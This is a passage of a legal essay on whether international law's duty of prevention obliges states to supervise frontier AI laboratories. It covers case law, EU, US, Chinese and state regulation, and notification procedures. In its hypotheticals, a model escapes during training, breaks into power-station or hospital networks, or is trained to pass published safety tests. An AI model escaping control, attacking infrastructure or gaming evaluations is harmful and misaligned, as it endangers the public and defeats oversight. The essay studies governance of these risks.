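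However, article 6 is probably less secure as customary law than article 3. The commentary supports it with Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel, but neither decision held that a state must require permits. The Trail Smelter tribunal did impose operating limits, but only on one plant and at the request of both governments. A state could reasonably argue that careful governments control some dangerous industries through inspections and penalties rather than permits.

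### Greater danger, greater care

The Commission made the required care proportional to the hazard. If an activity is "ultrahazardous", one that rarely goes wrong but could cause grave damage if it does, the state must take much more care in making policy and enforce it more vigorously. The relevant factors include the size of the operation, its location and the materials it uses. The Commission plainly wrote this list with factories in mind. For AI, a court might instead consider what the model can do, how many people can use it, how easily they can remove its safeguards, and whether the developer can withdraw it.

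In the Alabama arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States defined it as active vigilance, in proportion to the size of the problem and the strength of the government dealing with it. According to the Commission, the arbitrators seem to have preferred the American definition. If state A were the United States, state B's lawyers would certainly quote that definition against it.

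The British definition would suit most governments better today. State A could say that it treated its AI laboratory like its other software companies, which might be enough under a purely national standard. It is not enough under the Commission's standard if the laboratory's work is much more dangerous than other software.

In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), ITLOS's seabed chamber applied the same idea to different stages of one industry. It thought that prospecting for minerals was generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than commercial mining, so a state had to take more care at each later stage. Risk rises less reliably across the stages of AI development, from research to training to release. A model may be dangerous inside the laboratory if it can act on outside networks, and a public release with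 good safeguards may add little risk.

A state's resources also affect how closely it must supervise developers, although the authorities differ on how much. The Commission expects more from a state with a well-developed economy and administration, but requires some vigilance and monitoring from every state. The seabed chamber held that rich and poor states generally had the same obligations under the mining treaty, because it worried that companies would otherwise move to countries with weaker rules. The same worry applies to AI, but for now the disagreement has little practical effect because the states that host most of the leading developers can afford to supervise them.

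### Passing a law is not enough

The International Court of Justice (2010) decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill that a Finnish company, Botnia, had built on their border river with Uruguay's authorisation. A 1975 treaty required both countries to adopt appropriate rules to prevent pollution of the river. The court held that this was an obligation of due diligence, which required each state to adopt rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing them. Each state also had to exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for example by monitoring them.

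If A had passed an excellent AI safety law but never opened an investigation under it, B could rely on this passage. The Court was interpreting a treaty, but it has since used the passage to explain the customary duty to prevent environmental harm.

Argentina nevertheless lost its pollution claim. The Court compared the mill's discharges with the standards of a joint river commission and with Uruguay's own rules, and did not find that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. B would have the same burden of proof but no joint commission's standards to rely on.

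The seabed chamber concluded that a state could not supervise a mining company through a contract instead of legislation. A contract might not be an effective substitute for laws and administrative measures, outsiders could not enforce it, and it might be secret, which would make it hard for other states to check that the government had done its job. This is relevant to AI because several governments test models under agreements with the developers.

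The ruling does not make such agreements useless, and it may not apply to AI at all. The chamber was applying the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which expressly required laws, regulations and administrative measures, and no treaty requires these for AI laboratories. But the chamber's practical objections do not depend on the Convention's wording. If A's agreement with the laboratory lets the laboratory refuse a test, A has little control over it, and if the agreement is secret, B cannot tell whether A has any control.

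### What "stringent" adds

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) said that preventing significant harm to the climate system requires heightened vigilance and a "stringent" standard of due diligence. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had used the same word in 2024 because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm to the oceans. The Inter-American Court, whose opinion concerned human rights, used "enhanced". Christina Voigt concludes on Verfassungsblog that the three opinions together make the climate standard objective as well as stringent.

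The International Court of Justice said that the standard depends on the circumstances, including which obligation the state is carrying out, how much scientists know, how great the danger is and how soon the state must act. A state's capabilities matter too. The law firm Clifford Chance points out in *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) that the standard governs procedure as well as substance, so a government must both assess the risks and act on them.

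All three courts expected states to regulate private business. The ICJ quoted the law of the sea tribunal's remark that due diligence is particularly relevant where private persons carry out most of the activities. It also said that suitable measures under the Paris Agreement may include legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, together with enough vigilance to make them work. Foster notes in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that the opinion does not centre on private actors, but she considers it clear that states must regulate them. The Inter-American Court gave more detail. According to *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries*, a commentary on the private sector, the court identified several concrete obligations for states, including passing laws that place requirements on companies.

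No court has said what "stringent" adds to ordinary due diligence. The ICJ came closest when it said that each party to the Paris Agreement must do its "utmost" to make its climate plan as ambitious as possible. But in 2011 the seabed chamber had already defined ordinary due diligence as making the best possible efforts and doing "the utmost". The Inter-American Court listed elements of enhanced diligence, such as continuous monitoring and the use of the best available science, but a careful government would do most of these things under the ordinary standard. The main effect of "stringent" may be that judges are less willing to accept a state's reasons for doing little.

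B would have some difficulty extending the stringent standard to AI. The ICJ described the climate risk as "indisputably established", and nobody could say this about the risk of losing control of an AI system. B would do better to rely on the Commission's more general rule that care must increase with the hazard. That rule still requires a foreseeable danger, but not a scientific consensus like the one on climate change. If several tests have shown that a particular model can disable hospital networks, B would have little need for the stringent standard to argue that A should have supervised it closely.

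### A test with five parts

B's lawyers could turn this material into five questions about A's conduct. No court has adopted them as a test.

1. Did A have binding rules for developers of dangerous models? Article 5, Pulp Mills and the climate opinions all support this requirement, though a government has considerable freedom over what the rules contain.
2. Did the laboratory need A's permission before the risky step, which might be training the model, connecting it to outside networks or releasing it? This requirement comes mainly from article 6, so it has less judicial support.
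3. Did anyone independent of the laboratory check its safety claims? The Commission accepts that operators usually carry out their own risk assessments, but presumes that the state will appoint an authority to evaluate them, and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The authority need not be a government body.
4. Could A enforce its rules, and did it? Pulp Mills is the best authority for this. The seabed chamber also said that a state must make the obligations of a company it sponsors enforceable.
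5. Did A revise its rules as the science changed? Both the Commission and the seabed chamber said that precautions which are adequate at one time may not be adequate later.

The lack of one safeguard would not prove a breach. A government with no permit system, for example, might have good inspectors who can stop a release within a day. The Seabed Disputes Chamber left the choice of measures to each state, provided that the state acted reasonably, in good faith and not arbitrarily. A court would look at the whole system and at how officials applied it to the model in question.

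A survey of national laws can show what each government has put in place and what other governments have found practicable, but for the same reason it cannot show that any government is in breach.

### The European Union

As written, the EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the five-part test. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of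 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model, but they must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can check models independently through its power to evaluate them, but it need not evaluate every model. A 2025 code of practice contains more detailed commitments on outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops, which helps meet the fifth part of the test.

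The Act was not designed to protect people in state B. It requires developers to address systemic risks "at Union level", and its duties apply only to models placed on the EU market. If a laboratory in France made a model available only in South America, the Act would probably do little for people there. But most leading models are available in many countries, so a precaution that protects hospitals in Spain will usually protect hospitals in Chile too.

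The duty of prevention binds each member state individually, even where the EU regulates. France, where the AI developer Mistral has its headquarters, could cite the EU's AI Act as part of the care it has taken. But the Act does not cover military uses, so France would have to show how else it supervises those. The Commission's strongest powers under the Act are also very new, and under Pulp Mills a court would look at how the Commission had used them.

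### Federal measures in the United States

The US federal government offers testing but imposes very little binding law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI security. Under the order, developers may give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the order does not require developers to get a license or any other permission. Trump had postponed signing a broader version in May.

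The order provides for some independent checking. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the National Security Agency will administer classified benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Few other governments have comparable technical resources. But a developer can decline to take part, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

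*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This enforcement fits the American argument in the Alabama case that a diligent government should deter wrongdoers, but it targets users and would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

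Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it and objected to a confidential process. The seabed chamber's criticism of secret contracts applies here too, because another state cannot judge the framework without seeing it. Some secrecy is sensible, since a public list of the tests could help a developer train its model to pass them, but a summary of who must do what, and when, would reveal little about the tests.

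On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The external audits would be useful evidence of federal diligence only if officials learned the findings and could act on them.

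In January 2025 Trump ordered US officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, but Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in the June order and a national security memorandum that followed it. The 1975 river treaty at issue in *Pulp Mills* forbade both countries to weaken their technical requirements or penalties. General international law contains no such ban, so a government may relax its AI rules, though it would need a good explanation if the evidence of danger had grown since it adopted them.

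### California, New York and Illinois

Individual American states have filled part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These firms must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report on each new model by its release. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

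The law is useful to B even though it is a state law, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be Californians. The definition covers any risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A state department must also recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. But California does not require a permit or an outside audit, and a developer largely writes the framework it must follow. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required audits. A $1 million penalty is also small for a firm with billions of dollars in revenue.

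New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a specialised office to oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so until then it shows only what New York intends to do. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI developers.

International law treats these states' authorities as organs of the United States, so the United States can count their work as part of its own care. It would also have to answer for the gaps between them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. International law lets the United States choose between one national rule and 50 different state ones. But if the state laws disappeared and nothing binding replaced them, the United States would have less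 evidence that it meets the first and fourth parts of the test.

### China

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Providers of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a developer generally has to register before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials test how the model responds. China's system is the closest to prior authorisation of those described here. Regulators can also order a provider to correct or suspend its service.

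These checks mostly concern content, including political content, and the safety of users in China. A model that refuses every forbidden political question might still be able to attack a hospital abroad. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a model in Shanghai and offer it only abroad without going through the main approval process, although other Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data would still apply.

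The authorities have added to the rules several times, which counts in their favour when judging whether they keep the rules up to date. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks and closer safety supervision. In 2025 a standards committee published a second version of its AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons but is not binding. China clearly has the administrative capacity to control its developers, but B would ask whether officials had used it to look for dangers to people outside China.

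### Is the standard too vague?

A government could read all these decisions and still not know what to do. The seabed chamber admitted that due diligence is hard to describe precisely, and declined to tell states which measures to adopt. None of the decisions establishes whether six weeks of testing, for example, is enough.

The law often uses general standards of care. A surgeon must take reasonable care, and although no statute lists every precaution for every operation, courts can still recognise that a surgeon who operated on the wrong leg fell short. Similarly, a state that hosts a dangerous laboratory and has no rules, no inspectors and no power to stop a release would have difficulty defending its supervision, wherever the exact threshold lies. The standard is much less useful for comparing two serious systems of supervision. Its vagueness there would mostly help the host state, because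 the injured state must prove that the host's care was inadequate.

The better remedy is for states to agree on specific standards. In Pulp Mills, the joint river commission had turned the treaty's general duties into numerical water-quality standards that the judges could apply. States could do the same for AI, but so far they have not.

### Measuring care without settled practice

A stronger objection is that it is unfair to judge a state's care against a practice that does not exist. The Prevention Articles require national laws that incorporate "accepted international standards", and the Commission treated these as a necessary reference point for judging a state's measures. AI has few such standards. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and a test can become obsolete within months.

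No court could fault a state for failing to use a test that nobody had invented. But several precautions are already common: testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting its weights, keeping records and reporting serious incidents. The EU and California both require versions of these. Many developers have also promised to take them, and a government can make companies keep those promises before the science is settled.

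Common practice does not always set the limit either. In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. The crews had missed the weather warnings because the tugs' owners had not supplied working radios. Few other tug owners supplied them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An international court would not have to follow him, though his reasoning resembles the Commission's requirement that states keep up with technology.

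The argument from practice helps A most on prior authorisation. Neither the EU nor the United States requires developers to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model, and China's registration system mainly covers services offered to the public within China. If nearly every government that hosts these firms does without a licence, a court would hesitate to hold that reasonable care requires one. B could reply that these governments may all be careless, but judges would need unusually strong evidence of danger to accept that, and I doubt that a general survey of expert opinion would be enough.

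### Politics and constitutions

A's government may also say that it wanted to act but its parliament refused, or that its constitution did not allow it. The Alabama arbitrators rejected a similar defence from Britain, holding that it had to amend laws that were too weak. Nor can a federal government escape responsibility by blaming its provinces or states. In 1999, when Germany tried to stop the execution of a German citizen in Arizona, the ICJ said that Arizona's governor had to act in conformity with the international undertakings of the United States, but the execution went ahead.

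A constitution can still affect which measures are reasonable. American developers might argue that requiring a licence to publish model weights restricts free speech, or that a law forces them to publish opinions they do not hold. If the courts agreed, Congress could use other means, such as security requirements, confidential reports to a regulator or inspections with a warrant. The seabed chamber expected each state to work within its own legal system and take account of its particular characteristics. A can therefore choose how to supervise the laboratory, but it must still supervise it.

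## Assessing the risk and warning other states

A state can supervise its laboratories closely without telling other states what it learns. Articles 7 to 17 of the 2001 Prevention Articles set out a procedure for informing other states, which begins before the state authorises a risky activity and continues after something goes wrong. The procedure covers only activities that might cause significant physical harm abroad, so for many AI risks it applies at most by analogy.

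Suppose the laboratory in state A plans to train a new model with ten times the computing power of its last one. The last model could find flaws in office networks, and the laboratory expects the new one to be able to break into the systems that control power stations. It wants to start training in January and release the model in September. The articles fit this case fairly well, since a power cut in state B would be a physical consequence.

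### Who assesses the run, and what they must cover

Under article 7, A must base any decision to authorise the run on an assessment of the harm it might do in other countries. The laboratory could carry out the assessment itself, but the International Law Commission expected A to choose an authority to evaluate it. An auditor that works only for the laboratory would not meet this expectation. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The US government would still have to designate someone to evaluate the results on its behalf.

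The article does not list what an assessment must contain. In its draft commentary of June 2001, the Commission required only that an assessment evaluate possible harm to people, property and the environment in other states. For a detailed list, the Commission pointed to the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental impact assessment. The left column below paraphrases the treaty's nine items, and the right column suggests equivalents for AI, which no treaty or court has adopted.

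| Espoo Convention | Equivalent for the training run |
|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Size of the run, expected abilities, intended users |
| Reasonable alternatives, including not going ahead | A smaller model, a restricted release, no release |
| The environment likely to be affected | Foreign power stations and networks that are exposed |
| The likely impact and its significance | Tests of what the model can do, and an estimate of the damage abroad |
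| Measures to reduce the impact | Safeguards, and attempts to get round them |
| Methods, assumptions and data | How the testers worked and how hard they tried |
| Gaps in knowledge | Abilities that the tests might have missed |
| Plans for monitoring | Checks on how people use the model after release |
| A non-technical summary | A version that officials abroad can understand |

A test showing that the model can break into a certain kind of control system addresses part of the fourth row. To count as an assessment under article 7, the evaluation would also have to cover what would happen if someone used that ability against another country. The Commission's reason was that A must send the assessment to the states at risk, and those states need to know how they might be affected.

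GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, lists four dangers that worry governments with very different political systems: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems their operators cannot control. An article 7 assessment would probably have to cover all but manipulation, which usually has no physical consequences.

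Testing before release would also come too late for some dangers. If the model could escape during training, or while the laboratory's staff were using it, A would need an assessment in January. The model would not exist yet, so this assessment would have to be a forecast based on smaller models. A second assessment in the summer could test the finished model.

### When an assessment is compulsory

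In the Pulp Mills judgment of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment if a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The state must complete the assessment before the project starts and monitor the effects throughout the project's life. But the Court left the contents of the assessment to each state, and noted that neither Argentina nor Uruguay had joined the Espoo Convention. By the same reasoning, B could not insist on the nine items above unless A had accepted them.

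In its 2015 judgment on two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court said that a state must first find out whether an activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment. The Court also said that this principle was not limited to industrial activities.

One of the disputes concerned Nicaragua's plan to dredge the San Juan River. The Court concluded from the evidence that the dredging could not have caused a risk of significant harm in Costa Rica, and held that Nicaragua did not need a full assessment. The other concerned a road that Costa Rica had built, much of it beside the same river. The Court thought the project's size, its closeness to the river and the local conditions made the risk high enough to require an assessment. Costa Rica produced several studies, but it had carried them out after much of the road was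 built. It also argued that it had faced an emergency, but the Court rejected that argument.

State A would be in a similar position to Costa Rica if it let the laboratory start in January without asking what the model might be able to do. The previous model's record and the size of the new run are the sort of facts that should prompt a preliminary check. If A did check and found no serious risk, B would have to show that the conclusion was wrong.

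The 2015 judgment also supports articles 8 and 9. If the assessment confirms a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide on precautions. In a 2022 case between Chile and Bolivia, the Court applied a similar customary rule to states that share a river, and its climate opinion treats notification and consultation as part of due diligence.

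Courts have therefore accepted the core of articles 7, 8 and 9 as custom for environmental harm, but they have not done so for harm from software. In 2015, Judge Joan Donoghue also doubted that there was enough state practice to support rules as specific as those in the Court's judgment. Her objection would be much stronger for AI, because states have almost no practice of sending each other assessments of it.

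### Notice to B, or to everyone

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, article 8 requires A to notify the states likely to be affected and send them the available technical information, including A's analysis and the raw data. A must also pass on relevant information that becomes available later. A can't authorise the activity until it has received their responses, which they have up to six months to send.

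Six months is a long time in AI development. If the laboratory finished its tests in June and A then notified B, a full waiting period would delay the September release until December. Under the voluntary American framework, developers give their own government up to 30 days. But the six months are a maximum, and B must act in good faith, so it should answer within a few weeks if that is all it needs. A could also notify B in January and update it as test results come in, although A would then have to wait for B's answer before authorising the training. No court has treated the six-month period as customary international law.

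The Commission expected most activities covered by the 2001 articles to involve only a few states, such as the countries along a river. The laboratory's model might be used against a power station in any of the 192 other member states of the United Nations. A could argue that none of them is "likely" to be affected because nobody knows which one a criminal would choose. This argument would defeat the article's purpose, since the duty would disappear when the danger was most widespread. The Commission did recognize that a state may be unable to identify every state at risk in advance, and such a state must notify the others once it learns which they are.

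Two partial models exist for notifying all states. In its commentary on article 12, which concerns activities already under way, the Commission suggested that states could exchange information through international organisations if an activity affected many countries. The Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution requires states to notify all other states of a risk to the environment beyond national jurisdiction, including through international organisations. The resolution does not cover power stations, but its method of notification would suit AI.

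The method needs an organisation to receive the notices, and no international body has that job for AI. Sending the full technical file to every government would also be unwise, because some of them might use it to attack others, and it would probably leak. A would do better to send all states a short general warning and give details only to those that run the equipment at risk. B could ask for more if it had good reason to think it was exposed.

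### Consultation without a veto

Under Article 9, any of the states concerned can request consultations on precautions, and the states must agree at the start how long the consultations will last. If they cannot agree on a solution, A may still authorise the run but must take B's interests into account.

This compromise comes largely from the Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957. France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to generate electricity, and planned to return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its agreement. The tribunal disagreed, but said that consultations must be genuine, not "mere formalities".

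In Pulp Mills, Uruguay issued environmental authorisations for two mills before sending the assessments to Argentina. The Court held that this breached the procedure in the two countries' treaty, but it found no ban in the treaty on building after the negotiation period had ended. Similarly, B would have a good complaint if A approved the release before telling B, but B could not prevent the release by refusing to agree.

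Article 10 lists what the states should weigh: the risk and the means of reducing it, the value of the activity to A, the danger to the environment, who will pay for precautions, whether A could achieve the same benefits another way, and the standards that B applies at home. The Commission gave none of these priority. It quoted a German court, which said in a 1927 dispute over the sinking of Danube water that one must compare the injury to one state with the advantage to the other.

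In consultations over the model, B might ask A to postpone the release for three months so that B's power companies could repair their systems. A might offer to let those companies use the model first to find their own weaknesses. If B wanted stronger safeguards than A's law required, it could offer to help pay for them. A could fairly object if B had several laboratories of its own and did not require any of them to take such precautions. The Commission thought it might be unreasonable to expect much more of the state of origin than the affected state demands at home, though it did not treat this as conclusive.

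A would probably also argue that a delay might let a rival country overtake it. Article 10 allows the states to consider any relevant circumstance, including this one. But the argument is weak if the delay is short, since the Commission was concerned about precautions that would make an activity economically unviable, and a three-month delay would rarely do that.

### If A never notifies B

Under article 11, B can write to A without waiting for a notice, with a documented explanation of why it believes the run may cause B significant harm. The Commission wanted more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". A newspaper article about the dangers of AI would not be enough, but the laboratory's published tests of the previous model, together with its statements about the next one, might be.

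A must then take what the Commission called a "second look". If A still thinks it has no duty to notify, it must explain why in writing, and B can insist on consultations. During the consultations, B may ask A to take feasible precautions and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

Suspension is the most powerful tool the procedure gives B, though nobody knows how well it would work for AI. Delaying a release does less damage than stopping a half-built dam, and the laboratory could use the time for further tests. But the words "where appropriate" make it easy for A to refuse, and a suspension achieves little if B asks for it after the laboratory has published the model's weights.

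### After the release

After A authorises the activity, article 12 requires A and B to exchange information relevant to preventing harm for as long as the activity lasts. B must tell A if it learns something useful, such as a new way of getting round the model's safeguards. The exchange may have to continue after the activity ends if it has left something dangerous behind. The Commission's example was nuclear waste, and published weights are a reasonable parallel because people can go on using them after the laboratory has closed.

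Article 13 requires states to inform the people who may be affected, including those abroad, and find out their views. It has little support as customary law. Argentina relied on it in Pulp Mills, but the Court held that neither it nor the other texts Argentina cited created a legal obligation to consult the affected population. B's government could publish A's warning itself, and it should tell its own people who are at risk before it replies to a notice.

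Articles 16 and 17 deal with emergencies. A must prepare contingency plans, with B's help where appropriate, and the plans should include early warning systems. For the new model, A and B could exchange duty officers' telephone numbers and agree who can order the laboratory to shut down its servers. They could also rehearse what B's grid operators would do if the model got into their systems.

If an emergency occurs, A must notify the states likely to be affected without delay and by the fastest means it has. The Commission explained that "without delay" means as soon as the state learns of the emergency, so A should not wait until it knows how the model escaped. OpenAI's delayed notice to Australia in 2026 raises the related problem of a company that keeps the information to itself.

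The duty to give emergency warnings probably has the best legal support outside environmental law. Albania breached a similar duty in Corfu Channel, and states have accepted the duty in treaties on nuclear accidents, oil spills and rivers.

### What A can keep secret

Article 14 allows A to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. Most of what the laboratory knows about its model might fall into these categories. The weights and training methods are trade secrets, and A's intelligence agencies might want to use the flaws the model finds in foreign networks. A might even want to hide that the run is taking place.

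The Commission meant the exception to be narrow. A must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as possible. The Commission said this includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm that B may face. A could meet this minimum by telling B that a model due in September may be able to shut down a certain type of power station, and that operators should install an update before then. A would not have to reveal how the model works or describe the flaw that the update fixes.

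The commentary describes article 14 as an exception to the duties in articles 8, 12 and 13, and does not mention article 17. On this reading, A could not use secrecy as a reason to send no emergency warning, and could leave technical secrets out of the warning only if B did not need them to protect itself. Secrecy also does not excuse A from carrying out the assessment, since A has access to its own secrets.

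B would have trouble enforcing even this minimum. A decides what is vital to its security, and B usually cannot see what A has left out. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for naval orders, which Britain refused to produce, citing naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. The Court might treat A the same way, although B could still try to prove its case from other facts.

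In practice, secrecy would probably keep A from following much of the procedure before training starts, when A has the most to hide and B has the least evidence. It would interfere less with the duty to warn B after an accident, because A would then have its own reason to explain what happened. If a model from A enters B's power grid and A says nothing, B may conclude that A ordered an attack.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

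The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radiation. By the end of September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Pemmaraju notes that the Rio Declaration of 1992 emphasised a wider duty to give notice of activities that might seriously damage another country's environment.

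The 1986 convention applies to accidents involving listed kinds of facilities and activities, including every nuclear reactor, if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident and, as information becomes available, the likely cause, the characteristics of the release, weather conditions, monitoring results, and any protective measures taken or planned. Each party names a contact point, and the agency keeps one open around the clock.

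The convention has weaknesses too. Each government decides for itself whether a release could matter to its neighbours. The convention also does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five main nuclear powers have said they would do so voluntarily. An AI agreement would probably have a similar gap for military systems.

It would also be harder to decide what an AI agreement should cover than what a nuclear one should, because radiation has units and other countries can measure it. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, but a hospital may not notice a model in its network or know where the model came from. This makes a warning more valuable for AI than for a reactor, but also makes it easier for state A to stay silent.

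### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents after their leaders met in Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to the Associated Press report by Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements that they agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The statements are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one.

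In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said an obvious trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. American reporting rules are still mostly state laws, and California's normal 15-day deadline is far too long for an emergency warning.

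The two governments seem to have made little progress on these details. In remarks released on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct alert channel for prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how the governments would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A few days later, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end".

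Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The main AI result Bessent reported afterwards was instead an agreement between the two presidents that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

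The governments then set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is not clear whether that round took place or settled anything about the channel.

Unlike the 1986 convention, the channel does not yet have an agreed trigger, a list of what to report or an organisation to pass warnings on. Its existence is also weak evidence that either government accepts a legal duty to warn. States often set up hotlines because they are useful, and in Shenzhen Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The channel could still matter in a later dispute between the two countries, because once it works, a government that knew of an escaped model would find it hard to explain why it had not used the channel.

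The channel does not directly help third countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably discuss incidents such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in state B, neither government would have to warn B through the channel, and B would have to rely on the general duties described above.

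## Whether the duty can be breached before any damage occurs

So far state B has mostly complained about a hospital whose network has already gone down. Suppose instead that no damage has occurred yet, but the laboratory in state A is about to publish the weights of a model that can shut down power stations. Nobody in A's government has tested the model or has the power to stop the release, and B knows this. B may already have a claim that A has breached its duty of prevention, or it may have to wait until damage occurs.

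For most pollution, it is tolerable if a state breaches its duty only once damage occurs, because a government can pay a farmer for a lost crop and make the smelter install better equipment before the next one. But a claim that arises only after a pandemic has started comes too late to prevent it, and no state could pay for the damage. Until then, the duty would restrain a state only through the threat of a later claim, and a government that thinks disaster unlikely will not worry much about that.

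There are also reasons to make B wait until damage occurs. If B could bring a claim earlier, governments could challenge each other's safety rules whenever they disliked them, and a rival could use a claim to slow down A's AI industry. A court would have to decide how dangerous a model was without evidence from an accident.

Nobody disputes that B must show damage to get compensation. The dispute is about whether A has done anything wrong before the damage happens.

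### Article 14(3)

The textual argument that a breach requires damage rests on article 14(3) of the 2001 State Responsibility Articles, under which the breach of an obligation to prevent an event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues. If the event is significant harm in state B, state A is not in breach until B suffers that harm, however careless A has been.

Article 14 is mainly about timing. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) distinguished breaches that are over from breaches that continue. It gave Trail Smelter as an example of a continuing breach, because the obligation to prevent the damage was breached for as long as the pollution went on. It did not try to list the obligations that count as obligations to prevent an event. It wrote that the moment of breach depends on the particular rule, and accepted that obligations of prevention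 usually require only best efforts.

The Commission also discussed whether preparing for a wrongful act is itself a breach. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube, the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia breached the law only when it diverted the river. It had spent almost a year building the works to do so, but until the diversion it could have abandoned the plan. The Commission concluded that preparation is not a breach if it does not "predetermine the final decision to be taken".

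A could compare the laboratory's training run to those works, since the laboratory might still decide not to release the model. The comparison fails once the laboratory has published the weights, because nobody can take them back. Even before then it is imperfect, because Czechoslovakia was diverting the river itself, while A's obligation is to supervise someone else.

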